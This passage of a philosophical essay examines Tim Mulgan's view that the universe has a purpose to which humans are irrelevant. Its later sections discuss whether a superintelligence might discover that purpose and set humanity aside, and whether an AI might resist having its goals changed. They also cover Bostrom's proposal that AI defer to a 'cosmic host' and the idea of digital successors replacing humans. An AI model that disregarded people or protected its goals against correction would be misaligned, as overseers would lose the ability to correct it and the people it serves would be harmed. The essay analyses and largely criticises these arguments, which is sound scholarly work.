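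He then considers the objection that if many worlds exist and we shouldn't expect to live in one of the best, perhaps we should expect to live in a world of inert matter. He replies by comparing how special each view of mind makes us within our own world. Materialists believe we are conscious in an otherwise inert universe. Dualists believe something like a miracle has joined us to souls. Idealists believe we are minds, while other things are only ideas in minds. Panpsychists believe everything else is conscious too.

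This is the weakest step in the paper. Mulgan says humility means expecting neither a special world nor a special place within it. But his first argument puts panpsychist worlds among the better ones, so a panpsychist avoids claiming a special place for us by accepting that our world is somewhat special. Mulgan doesn't show that this is the humbler position.

Materialists can also deny that their view makes us special. A referee pointed out to Mulgan that if consciousness is reducible to matter, having it is nothing exalted. Mulgan suggests that panpsychists could answer that materialists who have not yet worked out the reduction are treating consciousness as special. That seems unfair, because for most of history nobody could explain digestion, yet few people thought it raised them above the rest of nature. Most materialists also think that many other animals are conscious, so humans would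 share any special status consciousness confers with animals such as bats.

The paper's strangest suggestion, made at the end, is that several minds might share one body, in particular God and a creature. Every place could then contain every level of awareness. Mulgan likes this idea partly because it is so deflating: a person might not be the most important creature even in their own body. He writes that significant understanding might be going on where he is, while he himself understands the cosmic purpose only as much as each of his neurons has understood his article. He also warns against thinking that the universe exists to wake up and that humans have the job of waking it. He concludes that humility supports panpsychism only in its most self-effacing form.

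### What we may owe to other minds

Mulgan's claims about non-human minds mostly concern what is likely to exist. He thinks there are probably very many kinds of creature and that some may be significant. Forrest reports that Mulgan also seems to allow that God might care about superior beings and not about us. The 2025 paper does not say that we should give way to such beings, or that a dog is worth as much as a human.

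If humans and dogs are both below the threshold, the difference between them does not matter cosmically, though it could still matter morally. Panpsychism alone does not imply that stones have moral claims, because a rudimentary mental property need not involve any capacity to suffer. Mulgan also discusses what it is good for God to create, which is a different question from what we owe to the things God creates.

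If our morality uses the same scale of value as the cosmic purpose, one superior being that mattered to that purpose might be worth more than any number of us. Charles Repp, criticising Goff in *Would our lives be more meaningful if the universe had a purpose* (Blog of the APA, 2024), imagines that humans' cosmic role is to be food for a more rational species. Mulgan gives us no cosmic role, so he avoids that version of the problem. But a consequentialist who ranked creatures by their cosmic value might still have to let the superior species eat us.

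Mulgan could block this, and protect us from beings superior to us, by saying that suffering counts equally whoever suffers, as many utilitarians do. But if equal suffering is *objectively* equally bad, a perfect God should presumably treat it that way too, and it is hard to see how our suffering could fall below a threshold while a superior being's equal suffering did not. Mulgan needs a principle that applies to us but not to God, and the distinction between valuable and significant creatures doesn't provide one.

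### What a convert would do differently

The invented characters in the book's dialogue have names such as Cosmo, Scaly and Mysty, after the arguments that converted them to AP. Forrest adds his own character, Slug, who "eats lettuce to the greater glory of God" and thinks God loves slugs, humans, angels and extraterrestrials alike.

An atheist can love cosmology as much as these converts do, but the converts have an extra reason to study the universe, because they can hope to learn what it is for. In his essay, Mulgan lists cosmology, evolutionary biology, mysticism, metaphysics and moral theory as activities that take on a new meaning.

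Converts would also rank some human goods differently. In Mulgan's example, God values complexity that arises from simple laws. A woman has one free evening a week and enjoys writing fugues and watching game shows equally. A fugue builds an intricate piece of music out of one short theme and a few rules, so it dimly resembles what God valued in the universe. If she converts, she gains a reason to write the fugue.

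The example makes more sense if God's choice of ordered creativity is evidence of its value. If God chose it because it is good, the choice doesn't make it any better, and treating the choice as an additional value would count the same value twice. Similarly, a chess novice who learns that a grandmaster prefers a certain move has reason to think more highly of it, even though the preference doesn't improve the move. On this reading, the cosmic purpose helps most where people are unsure how to rank things. Mulgan expects the adjustments to be small but important, since everyday moral life consists of balancing competing goods.

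Repp asks Goff why we should adopt the universe's goals as our own, and the same question applies to Mulgan. His best answer is that we should adopt them because they are good, not because they are the universe's. Moghri says much the same about his creative principle, which doesn't care about us although we ought to care about it. He recommends a simple, orderly life that respects the diversity of living things, and compares this to Daoism. But he also suggests that pain is bad because it usually prevents cosmic harmony, which implies that pain isn't bad when it doesn't prevent harmony. Mulgan avoids this implication by allowing that human well-being matters in its own right.

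It is harder to say whether converts could also worship the source of the universe. Mulgan returned to this question in a 2022 chapter, *Could We Worship a Non-Human-Centred Impersonal Cosmic Purpose?*, where he argues that if we could worship a God who doesn't care for us, we could also worship an impersonal purpose or its source. Goff told Warburton that the religious philosophers John Bishop and Ken Perszyk think an impersonal drive towards the good is a *more* fitting object of worship than a huge and powerful mind, which they compare to a dictator.

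We can still feel awe and admiration for a cosmic purpose that is not about us, because neither needs a response. Asking for help would be pointless, and gratitude would be odd, because we normally thank people for benefits they meant us to have. The awe and admiration that remain are recognisably religious, but many believers would miss being able to ask for help and give thanks.

### The individual and the collective

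Forrest says the book surveys so many moral theories that its conclusions are hard to summarise. Its overall position is that human well-being matters, but we overvalue the individual relative to the collective. Mulgan discusses act utilitarianism, the view that we should perform whichever act has the best results; rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules that would have the best results if generally accepted; and hybrids of the two. Forrest finds this persuasive but "not especially AP-ish".

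He has a point, because if humanity as a whole is irrelevant to the purpose, it has no more cosmic standing than its individual members. Mulgan also has reasons to think collectively that don't depend on AP. In *How should utilitarians think about the future?*, he argues that many possible future harms need a collective response, and that the central question for utilitarians is what moral code to teach the next generation. AP might strengthen the case for thinking collectively a little, because studying the cosmic purpose takes many generations.

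A more distinctive contribution of AP is what Forrest calls Mulgan's ethic of pure contemplation. If human activities have little cosmic significance, the best response to cosmic values may be to contemplate them instead of trying to promote them. This ethic is hard to combine with an austere morality that gives great weight to suffering. A convert to AP might have to choose between donating to a new telescope and to famine relief. The telescope would help people contemplate the purpose, but on Mulgan's view neither gift is likely to advance it, and famine relief would keep people alive. Since he expects cosmic values to change our priorities only modestly, the convert should choose famine relief, as a utilitarian atheist would.

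## What would it mean for superintelligence and humanity's future?

A person who came to believe in AP would probably go on living much as before. A superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human mind, might change much more, because it could rewrite its own motives. *What might superintelligences value?*, a short essay published on Oxford University Press's blog in October 2015, discusses this possibility. Mulgan probably wrote it, since it centers on a God "to whom we are simply irrelevant", and *How should utilitarians think about the future?* lists in its references a forthcoming paper of his called "Moral Philosophy, Superintelligence, and the Singularity".

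The argument has six steps:

1. A superintelligence can reliably benefit us only if it understands "from the inside" what it is like to have goals, pleasures, achievements and relationships.
2. Only a rational agent can understand this.
3. Rational agents who know enough may come to share the same values.
4. Such an agent will seek knowledge, and may discover a cosmic purpose.
5. That purpose may have nothing to do with us.
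6. So by trying to make a superintelligence friendly, we may produce one that sets us aside, and end up worse off than if we had never tried.

The author presents this as a worrying prospect, not a forecast. Even so, it depends on six steps, and all six together can be much less likely than any one alone.

### Does a friendly superintelligence have to be a rational agent?

A friendly superintelligence seems to need a good understanding of human lives. Some machines, such as thermostats, benefit us without understanding anything, but Mulgan has in mind a world dominated by superintelligences, where our fate depends on how they treat us in situations nobody foresaw. In those situations, a machine that merely kept us comfortable might do terrible things because it couldn't tell a shallow achievement from a deep one.

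It is less clear that the understanding requires first-hand experience. A male obstetrician can look after women in labour very well, though he will never give birth. He relies on what his patients tell him and asks when he is unsure. A superintelligence might likewise predict our judgements accurately, and check them with us, without having any experiences of its own. The author could answer that the obstetrician at least knows what pain is like, and that a being to whom nothing had ever felt good or bad would go wrong somewhere. That may be true, but the essay contains no argument for it.

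The second step seems shakier to me than the first, because a being can have inside understanding without rational agency. Dogs have goals that we can thwart and experiences that distress them, yet nobody expects dogs to converge on the correct moral theory. Convergence requires an agent that can step back from its goals and ask whether they are worth having. We might want a friendly machine to have some of this ability, so that it notices when we ask for something foolish. But recognizing that a request is foolish by human standards takes much less of this ability than asking whether those standards are any good.

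### Could a discovery change what it wants?

The essay presents the third step as a dispute between followers of the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Humeans hold that beliefs should fit the world but that desires are beyond rational criticism. If I believe it is dry outside when it is raining, I am mistaken, but if I merely want it to be dry, I am not. Kantians, as the essay describes them, hold that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so learning more should change what we want, and rational beings will end up wanting the same things.

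A reader called Joe objected in the comments that this is poor history, because Hume knew that facts can change desires. In Joe's example, you want to drink what you think is a glass of gin, but stop wanting to when you learn that it is gasoline. That discovery changes what you want as a means, but you still want gin. To move a superintelligence from serving humans to serving a cosmic purpose, a discovery would have to change its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake.

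The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The author grants that something like this looks reasonable. Superintelligence could develop from programs for making paperclips, fighting wars, winning at chess or comforting lonely people, and it would be odd if they all ended up with the same goals. The author also allows that a machine could be very good at achieving its goals without any rational sophistication, in which case Kantian convergence wouldn't apply to it. This concession weakens the Kantian argument, because if Kantians can say that any machine that doesn't converge was never fully rational, convergence becomes true by definition and can't be used to predict anything about machines.

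Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), notes an intuitive argument for the other side, that smarter people should, other things being equal, be better at moral reasoning. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But those scientists were human and had human sympathies to reason from. Knowing what is right is also different from caring about it, so a superintelligence could reason about ethics better than anyone and still not act on its conclusions.

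Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, expects superintelligences to recognise whatever reasons there are for respecting norms that hold across the cosmos. If the reasons are prudential, so that compliance benefits them, he expects them to comply. If the reasons are moral, compliance may depend on whether a superintelligence already has moral motives. In AP, the cosmic purpose brings no rewards to beings it does not concern, so a superintelligence in our position would have only moral reasons to comply. Mulgan's external reasons would apply to it, but it could still disregard them.

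The worry would remain even if Kant were wrong. Suppose the designers of a superintelligence give it the final goal of doing whatever is objectively good, expecting this to include looking after people. If it then concludes that the good doesn't include looking after people, it will still pursue the good. Hume could explain this, because the superintelligence is still pursuing the goal it started with. If the designers had instead made human welfare its final goal, reaching the same conclusion wouldn't change what it was trying to do.

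An agent might also resist having its goals changed. Parents would refuse a drug that would make them stop caring about their children, even if they knew they would be content afterwards, because they care about their children now. A superintelligence could protect its goals for the same reason. This is harder when the change comes from learning, because the agent, unlike the parents, can't know beforehand which discovery would transform it. An agent that had already come to doubt its goals might also welcome the change as a correction.

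Mulgan argues that a superintelligence could discover a cosmic purpose because every rational agent wants knowledge, which helps with any goal. This is true only up to a point. A machine that makes paperclips needs to know a lot about iron, but it may have no use for knowing why iron exists. It would investigate cosmic purposes if it thought the answer might affect paperclip production, or if its designers had made it curious. There also has to be a purpose to find, or at least a convincing case for one, and that depends on the arguments about fine-tuning and suffering.

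### Would it be right to set us aside?

Mulgan argues that we have no right to assume that correct values favour humans, so superintelligences that all arrive at those values might still treat us badly. He calls it "illicitly anthropocentric" to be optimistic about this convergence and worry only about superintelligences with arbitrary desires.

That warning is fair, but the opposite assumption also needs an argument. Kant thought that morality requires every rational agent to treat every other as an end and never merely as a means. Superintelligences that converged on his ethics would have to respect us, as long as we count as rational agents. In Mulgan's own ethics, human well-being matters, though not cosmically, and he writes on his University of St Andrews page that AP supports "a liberal impartial morality". A superintelligence that accepted all of Mulgan's philosophy would therefore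 believe that it ought not to harm us, even though the universe is not about us. The essay's machines conclude that we "do not matter at all", which is a stronger claim than AP.

The prediction that a superintelligence would disregard us is separate from the claim that it would be right to. It could discover a real cosmic purpose and draw the wrong moral conclusions from it, as people have often done with religions, or it could be mistaken about the purpose. The prediction is alarming whether or not the superintelligence would be right. To justify disregarding us, we would need a further moral premise, that agents should serve the cosmic purpose however much this harms creatures outside it.

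A superintelligence could set humanity aside without destroying it. Bostrom notes that human goals are fairly easy to satisfy with limited resources, since most of us would prefer a certainty of using one galaxy to a 1% chance of using a hundred. A superintelligence whose purpose was as easy to satisfy might leave us the Earth, but one that wanted to turn all available matter into instruments for understanding the universe would leave us alone only if it gave our interests some weight.

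Mulgan finally argues that trying to build a friendly superintelligence could be worse than not trying. As an invented example, suppose a superintelligence has a 10% chance of treating us well if nobody tries to make it friendly, and trying raises that to 50%. But if rational agents converge on a purpose that leaves us out, the attempt always fails. Trying is then worse than not trying only if the probability of such convergence is above 80%. If trying raises the chance merely from 10% to 12%, that threshold falls to about 17%. The argument is therefore much more worrying for people who already doubt that anyone can engineer friendliness. It also assumes that a superintelligence nobody has tried to make friendly might still treat us decently, and Mulgan doesn't say why it would. Another option is not to build a superintelligence at all.

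### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom's paper resembles Mulgan's work in mood but reaches nearly the opposite practical conclusion. He argues that humanity probably lives within a "cosmic host" of one or more very powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we inhabit, or a God. These beings may have norms, and Bostrom thinks we should design any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects those norms. He thinks it would be arrogant to insist that human norms prevail no matter what, given how far below the host we stand.

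He gives several reasons for deference. One is ordinary courtesy. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, you should probably leave it open, even if you are strong enough to shut it. Another is that if there are objective moral truths, beings who surpass us in every other kind of knowledge are more likely than we are to have found them. This second reason resembles cosmic humility, but it gives humility a practical use that Mulgan's version lacks.

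The host also differs from the purpose in AP because it consists of beings with preferences, who may care about us and reward or punish what we do. Bostrom suggests that the host might want us to build superintelligence, since our region would then come under its influence. Nothing like this follows from AP, because a purpose to which humans are irrelevant gives us no special mandate to build anything.

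Nobody knows what the cosmic host's norms are. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, criticises the idea for relying on poorly grounded assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens would want and whether their thinking would converge. Bostrom admits that we know too little about the norms, and he presents his paper as an exploration of one set of considerations. Until the norms are known, a machine built to obey them could only follow a guess about what they are, made by the machine or its designers.

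Even if superintelligences agreed, their agreement might have nothing to do with truth. Bostrom mentions that attempts to align AI with human values might, for all we know, mostly fail in the same direction, leaving AIs across many civilisations with the same unintended goal. In a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge discussed the fear that competition between fast-copying AIs would strip away their original values and leave identical maximisers of power and resources. He questioned whether competition would destroy all values. If it did, the survivors would agree only because competition had eliminated everything that disagreed.

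### Artificial successors

Mulgan's writing on future people doesn't rely on AP. The 2017 article that lists the superintelligence paper aims at a moral theory for the full range of credible futures, including digital and virtual ones. In *Utilitarianism* (2020), Mulgan explains that utilitarians are impartial between species, so which beings count is an empirical question. If well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain, and a spider could appreciate Mozart, its pleasure would count as much as ours. He expects future utilitarians to face similar questions about digital beings.

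This impartiality can lead to an argument for replacing humans even without a cosmic purpose. Under the simplest utilitarian theory in the book, we should maximise the expected total of pleasure minus pain. If the Earth could support either ten billion humans or a hundred billion digital beings who enjoyed life just as much, and the changeover were painless, this theory would favour the digital beings. Mulgan uses it only as a starting point. He divides it into ten claims and says that a utilitarian can reject seven of them, including the focus on total welfare and the focus on individual acts. His own theory is about which moral code we should teach the next generation, and it would be rash to teach people to welcome humanity's replacement when we could easily be wrong about which machines enjoy anything. In the article's abstract and the book's introduction, he doesn't take a position on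 whether digital successors could replace us without loss.

AP supports the case for replacement less than one might expect. Humans could be irrelevant to the purpose without machines being relevant to it, and a superintelligence might fall below Mulgan's threshold along with us. Even if the purpose gives no reason against our disappearance, that is not a reason in favour of it. In the Five Books interview, Goff reads the book as treating humans as a by-product on the way to something greater, which could easily be taken to mean AI. But if the purpose depended on us to build the minds that matter, we would be relevant to it. Cosmic humility also gives us reason to distrust the idea that humanity's cosmic task is to create its successors, because that idea flatters us.

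The case would be harder if machines turned out to be cosmically significant and we were in their way, as with the superior species that Repp imagined. Mulgan comes closest to a principle that would protect us in *Corporate Agency and Possible Futures* (2019), which is about corporate groups but includes artificial intelligence among its listed subjects. He wants to leave future people the moral resources to avoid domination by groups "that have no regard for human beings", and he would grant full moral personhood only to groups that reliably respond to moral reasons in the right way. Extending this test to AI would deny full moral personhood to a superintelligence that ignored our moral claims. It wouldn't settle how strong those claims are against a superior being, and Mulgan doesn't apply the test to that case in the paper's summary.

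He is also wary of futures in which people just get what they want. *Utilitarianism* describes a world with machines that can make any object out of air, and asks whether its inhabitants would sink into a stupor or "retreat into mindless virtual realities". If well-being requires more than satisfying people's current desires, some of these worlds are far better than others. People who accept AP would have a further reason to worry about virtual life, since those who lost interest in the actual universe would be unlikely to discover its purpose.

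### If humanity ends

Mulgan has given more attention to humanity ending without successors than to its being replaced. In *Philosophy for an Ending World* (2024), he imagines that the world will end in two hundred years and that nobody can prevent it. The book consists of debates and lectures by philosophers who live in that world, and it draws on his earlier work on divine purpose. In the abstract of a talk for the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2024), he calls this ending "a credible possible future" as well as a thought experiment.

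Because the end is two hundred years away, everyone now alive will die before it, so the fear of a violent death doesn't distort the question. But several more generations will be born if people choose to have children, and the last of them will have no successors. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose work Mulgan discusses, has argued that many things we do would lose their point if we thought humanity would soon disappear. A research programme that needs three centuries, for example, depends on people who will never exist in the ending world.

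Mulgan's central question is whether we could equip our descendants to flourish in the ending world even if we can't imagine flourishing there ourselves. He argues that we owe future people projects that, over generations, transform our inherited values so that those values still make sense at humanity's end. In a companion chapter of the same name, he aims only to show that the ending world is worth exploring.

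AP might help the inhabitants. If the purpose of the universe never depended on humans, our extinction wouldn't defeat it, and the last generation could go on studying and admiring it. Benevolent theists would have to explain why God let humans die out if they were an essential part of the plan, though they could appeal to an afterlife. But AP gives nobody a reason to welcome extinction or to stop trying to prevent it. We can't learn from the thought experiment how hard to try, because it stipulates that trying is useless. Mulgan's *Utilitarianism* is more helpful here. He notes that if we discount the future by 5% a year, spending one dollar now to avert a catastrophe in five hundred years is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost more than $137 billion. Like most utilitarian philosophers, he refuses to discount people's welfare merely because they will live later.

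Mulgan also thinks our uncertainty extends beyond the facts to which moral questions future people will face, how they will answer them, and what actually matters. This is a reason not to fix today's values permanently in a machine. But a superintelligence free to improve on our values could conclude that we are unimportant, a fear expressed in the essay. Mulgan's projects for the ending world involve the same freedom, but the people who revise the values will have to live by them.
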